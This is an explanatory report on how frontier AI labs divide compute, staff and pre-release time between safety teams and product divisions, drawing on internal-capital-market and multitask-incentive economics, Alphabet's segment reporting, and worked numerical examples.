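# How AI companies fund and supervise safety teams alongside product divisions

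## Divisions, headquarters and the safety function

Companies that train the most capable AI models, known in the field as frontier labs, employ people whose main task is to find, reduce or judge the risks of those models. These companies include OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet, Google's parent, which does this work through its research unit Google DeepMind. These staff make up a lab's safety function, however the lab groups them. They need the same processors, scarce engineers and time before a launch as the colleagues who build and sell products, but little revenue can be traced to their work. A lab's leaders therefore have to decide what resources these staff get, and who supervises them, without relying on revenue as companies normally do.

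Since the 1960s, historians and economists have studied the closely related problem of how a large company's headquarters divides money among several businesses and supervises them. Most of the vocabulary for the AI case comes from their work, although the fit is far from perfect.

### From departments to divisions

The simplest way to organise a large company is by function. The heads of manufacturing, sales and finance each run one activity for the whole company and report to the chief executive. A functional firm works well as long as it makes one kind of product. Once it makes paint as well as explosives, nobody below the chief executive is responsible for whether paint makes money. The heads of manufacturing and sales can blame each other, and the dispute goes to the chief executive.

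A multidivisional firm divides its business by product instead. Each division has its own factories and sales staff for one group of products and reports its own results. Headquarters no longer runs the business day to day, but still monitors the divisions and allocates capital among them.

In 1962, the business historian Alfred Chandler described how DuPont, General Motors and Standard Oil made this change in the 1920s. DuPont was organized by function and had expanded beyond explosives. General Motors had nearly the opposite problem, because its founder had bought many car makers and barely coordinated them. Both companies ended up with divisions overseen by a general office. *Three Essays on Strategic Capital Allocation* (Vieregger, 2013) treats the creation of a top-level executive committee responsible for long-term capital allocation as a fundamental part of Chandler's history. The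 form then spread widely. *A q Theory of Internal Capital Markets* (Dai, Giroud and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that firms with several divisions account for about three-quarters of American manufacturing output.

The economist Oliver Williamson gave the standard explanation, in 1970 and 1975, of why this arrangement should do better than a set of independent companies. He argued that the manager of a business knows more about it than any outsider and may prefer a bigger business to a more profitable one. No contract can cover every way of acting on that preference. A manager who may keep the cash the business earns will put much of it back into the same business, whether or not that is the best use. In a multidivisional firm, as Vieregger summarises the argument, a profitable division has to hand its excess cash to headquarters, and its manager then competes with other managers to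 get some of it back. Williamson described this as a miniature capital market inside the firm, and he regarded "the assignment of cash flows to high-yield uses" as the most fundamental attribute of the multidivisional form.

On this view, headquarters needs good information about the divisions to know where a dollar will earn most, and its control over funding gives managers a reason to take the monitoring seriously. Vieregger cites a McKinsey estimate that companies allocate more capital through these internal markets than they raise from shareholders and lenders combined. Economists disagree about whether the evidence shows that headquarters moves money to the best projects ("winner-picking").

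### Ranking the claimants

Accountants sort units by what their managers answer for. The manager of a cost centre, such as a legal department, answers only for what the unit spends. The manager of a profit centre answers for revenue minus cost. If headquarters also wants to know whether a profit justifies the capital behind it, it divides one by the other and gets the return on investment:

- Division A: $30 million profit ÷ $200 million invested = 15%
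- Division B: $50 million profit ÷ $500 million invested = 10%

Division B earns more money, and A still ranks first. Headquarters will usually also set a hurdle rate, which is the lowest expected return at which it will fund a project. It typically starts from what the company itself pays for capital and adds a margin for risk. With a hurdle of 12%, a plan to build more of A passes and a plan to build more of B fails. (Strictly speaking, the return on the next dollar should count rather than the return on past ones. A division with a poor average may have an excellent new project.)

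Cost centres are never included in this ranking because they have no profit to use as the numerator. Companies set budgets for cost centres such as legal departments by adding a little to last year's figure, looking at what rivals spend, or bargaining. A lab's safety function and most of its basic research are cost centres in this sense.

### One model, many users

Roughly four groups share the work of a frontier lab. Researchers design and train the models. Product staff turn a trained model into products customers pay for, such as a chat application, a coding tool or access to the model for other companies' software. Infrastructure staff keep the processors running. Safety staff study the model, test it and build protections around it. All four draw on one pool of compute, the processor time a lab uses to train, test and run models, and often work on the same model.

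Much of the multidivisional model also applies to AI companies. A central leadership controls a scarce resource, and the heads of the units know more about their own work than the leadership does and have an incentive to argue for a larger share. Some units earn revenue, so the leadership can compare them in the usual way.

In Dai and colleagues' formal model, a firm's two divisions are more separable than those of an AI lab. Each division has its own stock of capital, and its operating revenue equals that stock multiplied by its own productivity. The divisions share the firm's cash, and good or bad luck may affect both at once, but neither needs the other's machines to make its product. Car plants come reasonably close to this, but a lab's products all use its most valuable asset, the trained model, at the same time.

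Suppose a lab spends $90 million on a model that serves both a chat application and a business service. Before that cost, the application earns $100 million and the service $80 million, and each uses $200 million of other capital. If the finance staff split the $90 million equally, the application returns 27.5% on that capital and the service 17.5%. If they instead charge $70 million to the application and $20 million to the service, because the application uses the model more, the returns become 15% and 30%. The ranking reverses even though nothing in the business has changed. Every company with shared costs has this problem somewhere, but in a lab the shared cost may be the largest cost of all.

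Safety staff are harder still to separate, since part of their work goes into the product. When they train a model to refuse requests for help with a weapon, they change what the product staff sell. The firm modeled by Dai and colleagues can also raise cash by spinning off one division while the other carries on. It is unclear how a lab could spin off its safety function in the same way. Outside contractors could take over some of the testing, but they would still need the lab's model and cooperation.

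A lab fits the theory better than a car maker does in one respect, because it can easily reassign its processors between divisions. Dai and colleagues extend their model to a firm that can shift physical capital between divisions at little cost, and find that this makes the firm more valuable because headquarters can more easily channel resources to the more productive division. A cluster that served customers last week can, within technical limits, run a safety experiment this week, but the leadership can take it back just as easily.

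### Where the costs appear at Alphabet

Among companies with a frontier lab, Alphabet is the closest to a textbook multidivisional firm. It reports three segments. As of September 2025, according to Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information*, Google Services includes Search, YouTube, Android, Chrome, Maps and devices, and earns its money mainly from advertising, subscriptions and sales of apps and devices. Google Cloud rents out computing power and sells software to businesses, including business versions of Gemini, Google's family of AI models. Other Bets is a collection of smaller companies, including the robotaxi operator Waymo. Alphabet reports costs that it does not assign to any segment on a fourth line, Alphabet-level activities.

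The quarterly report to investors, Alphabet's *GOOG 10 Q Q2 2026* (2026), gives these operating results, in millions of dollars:

| | Q2 2025 | Q2 2026 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Services | 33,063 | 39,544 | 80,133 |
| Google Cloud | 2,826 | 8,814 | 15,412 |
| Other Bets | −1,246 | −1,799 | −3,899 |
| Alphabet-level activities | −3,372 | −5,789 | −11,180 |
| Total | 31,271 | 40,770 | 80,466 |

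According to a note under the company's table, the fourth line primarily reflects shared AI research and development. Alphabet's *ITEM 1. BUSINESS*, from its annual report for 2025, adds that the company has centralised advanced AI research and the development of the frontier models that serve its businesses, and that it counts this work under Alphabet-level activities. Neither passage names Google DeepMind, but that unit builds the Gemini models, so its shared work almost certainly falls under this line.

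How much of the $5.8 billion belongs to it is less clear, because the line also includes philanthropy, some legal fines and part of the cost of finance and personnel departments. Alphabet's *Information about Segments and Geographic Areas* puts the loss on this line at $9.2 billion in 2023, $10.5 billion in 2024 and $16.8 billion in 2025. The 2023 and 2024 figures include most of the cost of laying off staff and giving up offices, so the AI part has probably grown faster than the line as a whole.

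Alphabet has in effect declined to make the split in the chat-application example, which greatly affects the profits its segments report. Charging the whole second-quarter amount to Google Services would have cut that segment's profit by about 15%, while charging it all to Google Cloud would have cut Cloud's profit by about two-thirds, from $8.8 billion to $3.0 billion. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) gives Cloud's third-quarter operating income as $11.1 billion, up from $3.6 billion a year earlier, and some of that profit depends on models whose development Cloud does not pay for.

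Compute is a partial exception, because Alphabet charges Google Services and Google Cloud for their use of its technical infrastructure, so a segment that runs more work in the data centres bears more of their cost. The head of a segment can offset that charge with revenue, but the head of a safety team would have no revenue to offset it.

Alphabet does not rank its segments by return on investment either, at least in the form shown earlier. Its management compares results with an annual plan. The company says it does not evaluate segments using information about their assets, so the calculation has no denominator. In the quarter before October 2026, Alphabet put $51.4 billion into capital spending, mostly data centres and AI chips. TechCentral.ie's *Shares in Google owner Alphabet plummet on profit miss, ad slowdown* reports that chief executive Sundar Pichai told analysts that month to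 think of this investment as "a long-range planning process, not a short-term allocation exercise". His remark suggests that headquarters invests heavily in a shared asset and decides later how to divide it, whereas Williamson describes divisions bidding for each other's cash.

None of the four lines separates safety from other work. Google DeepMind's safety spending is presumably part of a research total included in Alphabet-level activities, so an outsider cannot determine the amount from these lines.

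### The work called safety

"Safety" covers several different jobs. Alignment researchers look for ways to make a model behave as its developers intend, including in situations that nobody foresaw or is watching. Other staff test models before release for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to give serious help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Others protect against misuse, for example by training the model to refuse certain requests or by running a second, smaller model that screens requests and answers. Monitoring staff look at what happens once people are using the model, and at what the lab's own AI agents do on internal systems. Security staff guard the model itself, above all its weights, the file of numbers that a thief would need to run a copy.

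These jobs differ greatly in how closely they relate to the product. Business customers want a service that outsiders cannot break into, so a product division has its own reasons to pay for security and for some misuse protection. It has much weaker reasons to pay for alignment research on models that do not exist yet.

In practice, it is also unclear who belongs to the safety function. On an investor call about AI responsibility, a Google speaker for Alphabet said that "everybody at Google is working on Responsible AI". He then described more specific work: testing models and developing mitigations with Google DeepMind, helping product teams with launches, and monitoring after launch. Both descriptions may be fair, but only the narrower one is useful for budgeting. If everyone counts as safety staff, nobody can tell whether the function has grown or shrunk, which is the reason for counting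 only people whose main job is safety.

### What a lab has to share out

The classic theory deals with money, but a lab's scarcest resource is probably compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, at the end of 2025, up from about 400,000 a year earlier, and that Anthropic probably had more than a million. Supply was still short despite this growth. The hourly price of AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent data-centre capacity from a competitor, xAI.

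Epoch AI estimates that about half of Google's computing power for machine learning goes to Google Cloud. Google DeepMind shares the other half with internal uses such as content recommendation systems. But the Cloud half includes processors that run Gemini for business customers, so this split does not separate the lab from the products. Google DeepMind also divides its own share among training runs, product use and safety work, but Epoch AI does not estimate how much goes to each.

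Headcount is slower to adjust than compute. A lab can reassign processors in days, but hiring someone who can design a good alignment experiment may take months, and that person is of limited use without processors to run it on. A safety team with many staff but little compute, or the reverse, can have much less capacity than either figure suggests.

A safety team's headcount does not measure how much time its researchers spend on safety. Ten people may belong to an alignment team on paper but spend most of a quarter helping to prepare a new model for launch.

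The last item is time before a release, which appears in no budget. Testers can do some work on early versions, but for the most important results they need something close to the model the lab will release. That testing therefore takes up weeks when product staff could already be selling the model.

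## How headquarters divides capital among divisions

Economists call Williamson's miniature capital market an internal capital market. They began to model it more carefully in the 1990s, partly because diversified companies, which operate in several lines of business, often traded for less than a comparable set of specialised companies would have. If their headquarters were good at dividing capital, they should have traded for more.

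Later models differ mainly in their assumptions about division managers and the chief executive, and those assumptions matter a lot for a unit that cannot show a profit.

### Picking winners

Stein (1997), in *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources*, begins by contrasting headquarters with a bank. Headquarters has control rights over its divisions, so it can take cash that one division has earned and invest it in another. A bank can refuse a loan, but it cannot move cash this way between its borrowers.

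Suppose one business has $10 million in cash, and its best project returns 5% a year. Another has no cash but has a project that returns 20%. If they are separate companies, the second may fail to borrow the money because lenders do not trust its forecasts. If they share a headquarters, it can move the $10 million to the second business, raising the yearly return from $0.5 million to $2 million without any new borrowing. Stein argues that this kind of winner-picking can create value even when headquarters does nothing to improve the firm's access to outside credit.

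A chief executive may have selfish reasons for wanting a bigger company. *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets* (Scharfstein and Stein, 2000) explains why Stein did not think this would distort her choices among divisions. Her personal benefit from running the company should rise roughly in line with its value, so once the total budget is fixed, she would rather divide it in a way that makes the company more valuable. She may favor a pet project, but that cannot explain why many companies would make the same mistake in the same direction.

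Stein also concluded that headquarters may divide capital better when it oversees a small, focused set of projects. A frontier lab probably fits that description better than a conglomerate, because its units all work on closely related technology.

His model makes the large simplification that division managers are passive, as Gautier and Heider (2002) point out in *The benefit and cost of winner-picking*. The managers do not lobby, threaten to leave or work less hard when headquarters takes their money.

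### Paying managers in capital

Scharfstein and Stein let the managers respond. In their model a company has two divisions, and each manager has a fixed amount of time. He can spend it running his division or improving his bargaining position, which economists call rent-seeking. In the main version he polishes his résumé by going to industry conventions and accepting needless speaking engagements, so that another employer would offer him more. In another version he makes himself hard to replace, for instance by keeping the division's accounts opaque. Later the chief executive divides up new capital, and she has to keep both managers because output falls if either one leaves. A manager stays if

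*wage + b × (output of his division) ≥ his best outside offer*

where *b* is the small fraction of the division's output that he enjoys personally, as perks or the pleasure of running something large.

The manager of a strong division is usually content because he already expects a large budget, and he would lose a lot of output for every hour he spent on his résumé. The manager of a weak division expects a smaller budget and would lose less output, so he does more rent-seeking and needs more persuading to stay.

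This would not distort investment if the chief executive paid the manager the difference in cash. But she is an agent too, employed by shareholders who cannot watch everything she does. If she saves cash on managers' wages, she can spend it on things she likes, such as travel. Even if she cannot spend the money herself, lower wages raise reported profits, and with them her bonus or the price of her shares. Shareholders can make sure she spends the capital budget on physical capital, but they cannot control which division gets it. Giving a manager's division a larger share of that budget therefore lets her keep him happy while paying him less cash.

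Suppose that the chief executive and the weak division's manager each get a personal benefit worth 5 cents from every dollar of output they oversee. The next dollar of capital would produce $1.50 in the strong division and $0.90 in the weak one. Sending it to the weak division costs the company 60 cents of output, which reduces the chief executive's benefit by 3 cents. The weak division's manager gains 4.5 cents, so she can cut his wage by that much and still keep him. She therefore gains 1.5 cents overall by sending the dollar to the weak division, whereas an owner who bore the full 60-cent loss would send it to the strong one.

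In general, if the chief executive enjoys a fraction *c* of output, she will keep shifting capital until the last dollar in the strong division produces, at the limit, 1 + *b*/*c* times as much as the last dollar in the weak one. Here that limit is 2. She stops sooner if the weak division's manager is satisfied or the strong division's manager becomes restless. When *c* is close to 1, as it would be for an owner, the distortion almost disappears.

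The result is a cross-subsidy, which finance researchers also call "socialism", in which a stronger division's earnings pay for a weaker one. In the model, this is most likely when the divisions are very unequal. When both divisions are strong, both managers are content. When both are weak, taking capital from one manager to please the other would only make the first one complain, so the chief executive pays both in cash. When both are middling, both managers may get on with their work, or each may lobby because he expects the other to, which leaves both worse off.

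Scharfstein and Stein think the point applies well beyond chief executives, because anyone inside an organisation who controls a resource will be tempted to trade it for favours. In their example, the person who assigns courses at a business school gives the head of recruiting a light teaching load and gets to hire a favourite candidate in return. In a lab, whoever schedules the processors could make similar bargains.

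### Buying cooperation between unequal divisions

*The Cost of Diversity* (Rajan, Servaes and Zingales, 2000) predicts a similar pattern for a different reason. In its model, headquarters wants to maximise value but has limited power over its managers. NBER's summary of the working paper, *The Diversification Discount and Inefficient Investment* (1998), uses Gucci handbags and perfume as an example. Each division can invest in the quality of the shared brand or make investments that raise its own profits but damage the brand. The company does best if both divisions protect the brand, but a manager may still prefer the selfish investment because it raises his standing outside the firm or because he will not have to share its returns.

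The more unequal the divisions are in resources or opportunities, the more tempted their managers are not to cooperate. Headquarters cannot simply order them to cooperate, but it can change their budgets beforehand. Moving funds from the division with better prospects to the one with worse prospects narrows the gap and makes cooperation more attractive to both managers. Headquarters accepts some poor investment because a failure to cooperate would be worse. If the divisions are already fairly equal, it doesn't need to do this, and money flows to the better opportunities, as Stein expected.

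If Scharfstein and Stein are right, shareholders can reduce the subsidy by giving the chief executive a larger stake in the company's value. But according to Rajan and colleagues, even a sole owner would pay the subsidy.

### When reallocation weakens effort

Headquarters can lose by always sending money to the best project. *Reallocation of corporate resources and managerial incentives in internal capital markets* (Brusco and Panunzi, 2005) models two managers who each choose how hard to work. Harder work makes a manager's division more likely to earn a unit of cash. Headquarters learns which division has the better investment opportunity only afterward. Each manager gets a fraction of what his own division later produces and nothing from the other division.

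Call the poor return *R*, the good return *R* + Δ, and the chance that a given division turns out to have the good one *p*. A manager's effort is proportional to what he expects a unit of cash to produce in his own division:

- if each division keeps its cash: *R* + *p*Δ
- if headquarters gives all the cash to the winner: *p*(*R* + Δ)

The second figure is always smaller, by (1 − *p*)*R*, because under winner-picking a manager with poor opportunities loses his cash to the other division and gets nothing from it. If he kept the cash, he would get something from it even with poor opportunities.

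Whether the company gains overall depends on how much better the good opportunity is. The table applies Brusco and Panunzi's formulas to two invented cases in which each division is equally likely to be the winner. A unit of cash in the poor project always returns 1.2. (Effort and total return are in relative units.)

| | Good project returns 2.2 | Good project returns 3.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Each manager's effort, divisions keep their cash | 1.7 | 2.4 |
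| Each manager's effort, winner takes all | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Company's total return, divisions keep their cash | 5.78 | 11.52 |
| Company's total return, winner takes all | 4.84 | 12.96 |

In the first case, winner-picking cuts effort by about 35% and leaves the company 16% worse off, even though headquarters invested in the right place. In the second case, the company gains 12.5%. With equal odds, the good project has to return about 2.4 times as much as the poor one before winner-picking makes the company better off.

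In the first case, headquarters would like to promise in advance not to move money between divisions. But once the cash has come in, moving it is always profitable, and the managers know this. Gautier and Heider argue that a headquarters which maximises value cannot fully commit not to intervene when a strong division needs funds and a weak one has them. They add that the manager of a strong division also has less reason to work, since headquarters will give him the other division's cash if he fails to earn his own.

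Brusco and Panunzi find the problem worst when one division earns a lot now but has poor prospects, while another earns little but has good prospects. The manager of the first division can be fairly sure that headquarters will give the money it earns to the second, so he has less reason to earn it.

### Evidence from company accounts

In a 1997 paper, Owen Lamont used the 1986 collapse in the oil price to test whether divisions' budgets depend on each other. Oil companies lost much of their cash in the collapse, but many also owned businesses outside the oil industry whose own prospects had not obviously changed. Lamont compared those businesses' investment with that of other firms in their industries and found that the oil companies had cut it significantly. The cuts fell mainly on units that the rest of the company had subsidised the year before.

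Govert Vroom, Timo Sohl and Brian McCann found that foreign subsidiaries can suffer disproportionately when a crisis hits a multinational's headquarters (IESE Business School, 2025).

Lamont's test shows that companies move money between divisions, but not whether it goes to the divisions with the best opportunities. Hyun-Han Shin and René Stulz studied this in 1998 using Compustat, a database that breaks American companies' accounts into business segments. As Scharfstein and Stein report, they found that a segment's investment depended on the cash flow of other, unrelated segments in the same company. The segment with the best opportunities got no special treatment, which is hard to reconcile with winner-picking.

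Rajan and colleagues used a similar data set, which in the working paper covers 108,050 firm-segment-years (one segment of one firm in one year) from 1979 to 1993 and excludes financial firms and those with sales below $20 million. Diversified firms were worth 9.6% less on average than comparable single-segment firms, although many traded at a premium. Compared with specialised firms, the diversified firms invested relatively more in weak lines of business and less in strong ones. This pattern was strongest where the lines of business were most unequal, as expected under both theories of cross-subsidy.

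In another study, in 1998, Scharfstein found that investment by conglomerate divisions hardly responded to their opportunities, though it responded more when top managers owned more of the company's shares. This supports his and Stein's account, in which the chief executive's own incentives are part of the problem.

Judging how well headquarters divides capital requires knowing how good each division's investment opportunities are, which is hard to measure. The usual measure is Tobin's *q*, the market value of a business divided by the cost of replacing its assets. A high *q* suggests that investors expect new investment in the business to be profitable. But a division has no share price, so researchers generally assign it the *q* of specialised firms in its industry. If a conglomerate's chemicals division is unlike the typical chemicals company, headquarters may appear to ignore the division's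 opportunities even though it is investing sensibly.

According to Brusco and Panunzi's summary of Toni Whited's 2001 work, the evidence of inefficient allocation disappears once she corrects for the measurement problem. Judith Chevalier compared how firms invested before and after they merged with businesses in other industries, and found no change. If the misallocation was there before the merger, the internal capital market cannot have caused it. Other researchers have questioned the diversification discount itself, because weaker firms may be more likely to diversify.

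On the other side, Scharfstein and Stein cite a study that followed the same divisions before and after their parent companies spun them off. The divisions' investment was much less sensitive to *q* while they were inside the conglomerate. Following the same divisions avoids the worry that divisions and independent firms are different kinds of business, though companies choose which divisions to spin off and when.

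Dai and colleagues list later studies on both sides and conclude that in real companies, headquarters probably tries to put money where it is most valuable while division managers pull it elsewhere. That seems a fair reading. The evidence that budgets inside a company affect each other is much stronger than the evidence that headquarters systematically favours weak divisions.

### What finance chiefs say they do

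Researchers have also asked the people who make these decisions. For *The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms*, Hoang, Gatzer and Ruckes sent a questionnaire in 2010 to 992 diversified companies in eleven Western European countries. Chief financial officers at 115 of them returned it.

Most respondents recognised the problems the models describe. About 71% agreed that division managers know more about their businesses than headquarters does. About 56% agreed that division managers try to influence how headquarters allocates capital, and just over half said the cash-flow forecasts they receive are biased upward.

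The survey also suggests that winner-picking and cross-subsidy go together. About 84% of companies at least sometimes moved funds from divisions with plenty of cash to divisions with better opportunities. 47% at least sometimes spread money more evenly than financial criteria alone would justify, though only 12% did so often or always. Companies that regularly picked winners were more likely to spread money this way (52%, against 22% of other companies).

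The finance chiefs' reasons for evening out capital across divisions only modestly support the theories. Of the 54 who did so, 37% said it was important that a budget signals a division's future role in the company. A fifth chose preventing opportunistic investment, the motive closest to Rajan and colleagues' model. Only 13% said that evening out helped to keep division managers, as Scharfstein and Stein's model implies, though finance chiefs may be reluctant to tell a researcher, even anonymously, that their company rewards managers with misdirected capital.

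About a quarter of the companies sometimes restricted a division to the cash it had earned. This was more common where the finance chief saw serious conflicts of interest with division managers (41% versus 18%). Under such a rule, headquarters gives up winner-picking, or moving money to the divisions with the best prospects. This is roughly the commitment that the managers in Brusco and Panunzi's model would want.

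The most relevant result for a safety function concerns the information that goes into a decision. The figures are the shares of finance chiefs who rated each factor very or highly important:

| Factor in allocating capital | Share |
|---|---|
| Top management's own strategic information | 83% |
| Assessment of division managers' abilities | 79% |
| Ability to carry out the project, such as staff and knowledge | 79% |
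| Internal rate of return | 70% |
| Net present value | 70% |

The standard financial measures of a project are its internal rate of return, which is its expected yearly percentage return, and its net present value, which is what its future cash flows are worth today minus the cost. Finance chiefs rated both below their own judgment of the strategy and the people. So even ordinary companies do not simply rank projects by forecast return.

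However, some of their defences against inflated forecasts would be hard on a unit like safety. About 69% thought it important that proposals contain information headquarters can verify, and 53% deliberately set the hurdle rate above the company's true cost of capital. Both practices would disadvantage a manager who has a good project but few verifiable numbers.

The survey records only what finance chiefs believed in 2010, and more than half of them were in German-speaking countries. The researchers could not check the answers against what the companies did.

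### Four blocks of compute

In an invented example, a lab's leadership has four blocks of compute to divide among two products and the safety function. Each additional block is worth less to a unit than the one before. Safety work is worth about as much as the products, but its staff can demonstrate only a fifth of that value because most of the benefit is harm that never happens. Values are in millions of dollars.

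| | Product A | Product B | Safety, true value | Safety, value it can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 60 | 50 | 55 | 11 |
| Second block | 45 | 35 | 40 | 8 |
| Third block | 30 | 25 | 20 | 4 |
| Fourth block | 20 | 10 | 10 | 2 |

If leadership ranks requests by the returns each unit can show, the top four are 60, 50, 45 and 35, so each product gets two blocks and safety gets none. The total true value is 190. If leadership could see true values, it would choose 60, 55, 50 and 45. Safety would get one block in place of Product B's second, and the total would be 210.

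Buying more compute at first increases the loss from ranking by shown returns, from 20 to 30 with five blocks and to 50 with seven. Safety gets its first block only when there are eight to share, and a hurdle of 15 would leave that eighth block idle instead. Better measurement would help, but to beat Product B's claim of 35, safety staff would have to demonstrate about 64% of the value of their first block, up from 20%.

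A cruder rule does better here. If the leadership gives every unit one block and awards only the fourth by shown returns, the total is 210, and it doesn't have to measure safety. Even two blocks for safety and one for each product give 205, which is still better than giving safety none, but three blocks for safety and one for Product A give 175, which is worse.

This result depends on the numbers. If safety's first block were actually worth 20, guaranteeing it would cost the lab 15. The leadership cannot tell which situation it is in from the returns it is shown.

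### A unit without measurable returns

These models and the data describe divisions that earn money, so applying them to a safety function is an inference. Each model leads to a rather different conclusion.

Stein's account implies that a safety team will probably be starved of funds, as in the first ranking above, but only if headquarters counts nothing except returns it can see. The European finance chiefs did not behave like that. A leadership that believes in safety work can fund it on judgment, as companies fund plenty of other things. But with no figures to justify it, such funding is vulnerable if the leaders change their minds or money runs short. The oil companies' cuts fell on the units they had been subsidising. In Dai and colleagues' model, a company that is short of cash also favours its low-risk division over its more productive one. Risk there means unsteady cash flow, not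 danger from AI models, so a safety team, which brings in no cash, would not benefit from that preference.

Scharfstein and Stein's model suggests that a lab would subsidize its safety team, because a head of safety with little revenue resembles the manager of a weak division. If rival labs would hire this person and the chief executive wants to prevent that, extra compute is a convenient way to do so, and it may work better than salary on researchers who mainly want to run experiments. But the size of the subsidy would then depend on how much the departure would hurt the chief executive, and would match the value of the research only by luck. In the four-block example, a head of safety whom the chief executive badly needs to keep might get three blocks, while one who is easy to replace might get none. The lab does worse than 210 in both cases. Trying to become harder to lose would also take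 the head of safety's time away from safety work.

If Rajan and colleagues are right, a safety team's budget depends on whether other units need its cooperation. Product staff who cannot launch without the team's help have a reason to want it properly funded. If they can launch without it, headquarters doesn't need to fund the team to secure its cooperation.

Brusco and Panunzi's mechanism applies less directly to a safety team, which earns no cash for headquarters to take. But it does suggest that if headquarters funds safety out of product earnings, product managers may work a little less hard because they keep less of what they earn. Safety researchers who expect to lose their processors at the next product launch may also have good reason to choose short experiments over valuable long ones.

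In the survey, finance chiefs put more weight on the abilities of division managers where the company's businesses were unrelated (88% against 72%), which is where headquarters probably finds the work hardest to judge. Safety research is extremely hard to judge from above, so its funding may depend largely on whether a lab's leaders trust the person in charge. That can serve a safety team well while the person stays, but OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in 2024 after both of the team's leaders left.

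## Why safety work is hard to score

The four-block example assumed that safety staff could demonstrate only a fifth of what their work was worth. There are several reasons to expect a gap like this, and a measure that deals with one often does nothing about the others.

### Harm that never happens

Suppose a safety team spends six months making a model refuse to help with attacks on power grids, and a year after release nobody has used the model in such an attack. The team may have prevented one, but it is also possible that nobody tried, or that someone tried and would have failed anyway. To find out, the lab would have to know what would have happened without the protection. A product manager can often answer that sort of question by giving a new feature to half the customers and comparing the two halves. A lab can test safeguards against minor harms the same way, but removing protections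 against serious attacks for half its users would be too dangerous.

Severe accidents are also too rare for a lab to learn much from how often they occur. Suppose current safeguards leave a 1% chance of a severe accident each year, and a new programme would halve it. The chance of ten years without an accident is about 90% without the programme and 95% with it, so ten accident-free years would be almost no evidence that the programme worked. It would take about 600 such years for the record to favour the lower risk by 20 to 1, but labs replace their models every few months.

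Safety research is also hard to score because its benefits come late and often go to people outside the lab. A method for detecting deception may matter only once models can deceive well, which could be several budget cycles away. If the lab publishes the method, rivals get part of the benefit. Anthropic, for example, released the code from its August 2026 study of automated safety researchers so that others could use it on their own models. The lab's accounts also leave out most of the harm to outsiders that its safety staff prevent, which matters when deciding the size of the budget.

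Some safety work also improves the product. A model that invents fewer facts is safer and easier to sell, but if revenue rises after its release, nobody can tell how much of the increase came from the safety team's work and how much from the larger underlying model. Other safety work makes the product worse, for instance by causing a model to refuse harmless requests. Customers complain about the refusals within days, while the safety benefit stays invisible.

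### Two tasks and one measure

A lab's leaders can go wrong by measuring and rewarding product work as precisely as they can while trusting people to look after safety as well. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) showed why in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*.

In one case of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employee divides effort between two tasks that are both valuable to the employer, but the employer can measure only the first, and with some error. The employer pays a salary plus a bonus *b* for each unit of measured output. A higher bonus makes the employee work harder on the first task, but it also makes pay less certain, so an employee who dislikes risk wants a higher salary in return. If the tasks compete for the same time and attention, a higher bonus also makes the employee do less of the second. Their example is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores, and who therefore spends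 less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

For two tasks of equal value, with effort costs that rise at the same rate, the best bonus is

*b* = (1 − *g*) / (1 + *k*(1 − *g*²))

Here *g* is how strongly the tasks compete for effort, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (every hour on one task is an hour lost to the other). The term *k* is the employee's risk aversion multiplied by the noise in the measure. A bonus of 1 would give the employee the full value of each extra unit.

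The formula comes from setting the gain from a slightly higher bonus equal to its cost, which is the condition for the best bonus. Per unit of bonus, effort on the measured task rises by 1/(1 − *g*²) and effort on the other falls by *g*/(1 − *g*²), so the employer gains (1 − *g*)/(1 − *g*²) in output. The employer has to pay the employee *b*/(1 − *g*²) for the extra effort and *kb* for the extra risk.

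The table uses *k* = 0.5. The last column gives the bonus an employer would choose if the unmeasured task were worth nothing, or if the employer had forgotten about it.

| Competition between tasks (*g*) | Best bonus | Best bonus if the second task is ignored |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

When an employee can easily shift effort between two tasks, a bonus for the first draws effort away from the second, so the bonus should be smaller. An employer who ignores the second task will instead raise the bonus, because the employee responds strongly to it and it seems worth paying.

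Measuring the first task better barely helps. Even with no noise, the best bonus is 1 − *g*, or only 0.1 when *g* is 0.9. If the unmeasured task is worth twice as much as the measured one, the best bonus falls to zero at *g* = 0.5.

Some safety work also helps the product, which makes *g* negative and the best bonus higher (1.09 at *g* = −0.5). Security for business customers may be an example. Alignment research on future models probably isn't, since it uses the same engineers and processors as the next launch.

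The formula also assumes that the employee does some of the unmeasured task without extra pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that people may enjoy work up to a certain amount. The assumption seems reasonable for safety researchers, many of whom chose the field because they worry about the risks, but less so for a product manager with a deadline.

### Weak incentives, separate jobs and shares

One remedy is to keep incentives weak on the measured task. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home renovation contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time. The homeowner can easily check the completion date but cannot measure attention to detail, which a builder with a bonus for speed would neglect. Similarly, if a product manager is supposed to take care over safety, little of their pay should depend on launch dates. The lab would then get somewhat less effort on the product.

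The other remedy is to split the work into separate jobs. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of two employees, the employer does best by giving one the tasks that are hardest to measure and the other the tasks that are easiest to measure, and paying strong bonuses only for the latter. This is an argument for having a separate safety function, so that product staff can earn bonuses on revenue while safety researchers receive a salary.

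Some tasks can't be divided between teams. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that a factory worker can always trade care for speed. Similarly, an engineer who designs a training run makes many small choices that affect safety, and nobody on another team can make them instead. Their model also leaves out the possibility that one team will obstruct another. Safety staff in a lab need help from product staff, who lose more by helping when bonuses reward product work more strongly.

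Company shares weaken both remedies, flat salaries and separate safety jobs. Shares act as a bonus tied to the value of the whole company, which investors judge largely by its revenue and its latest models. A product manager with a flat salary and $5 million in shares still has a strong incentive to raise that value. A safety researcher with the same shares has much the same financial interest, despite having a separate job.

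Owning company shares may not affect ordinary effort much, because one person's daily work hardly moves the share price. It matters more when an employee has to recommend for or against a release. A delay that cut the company's value by 2% would cost an employee with $5 million in shares $100,000.

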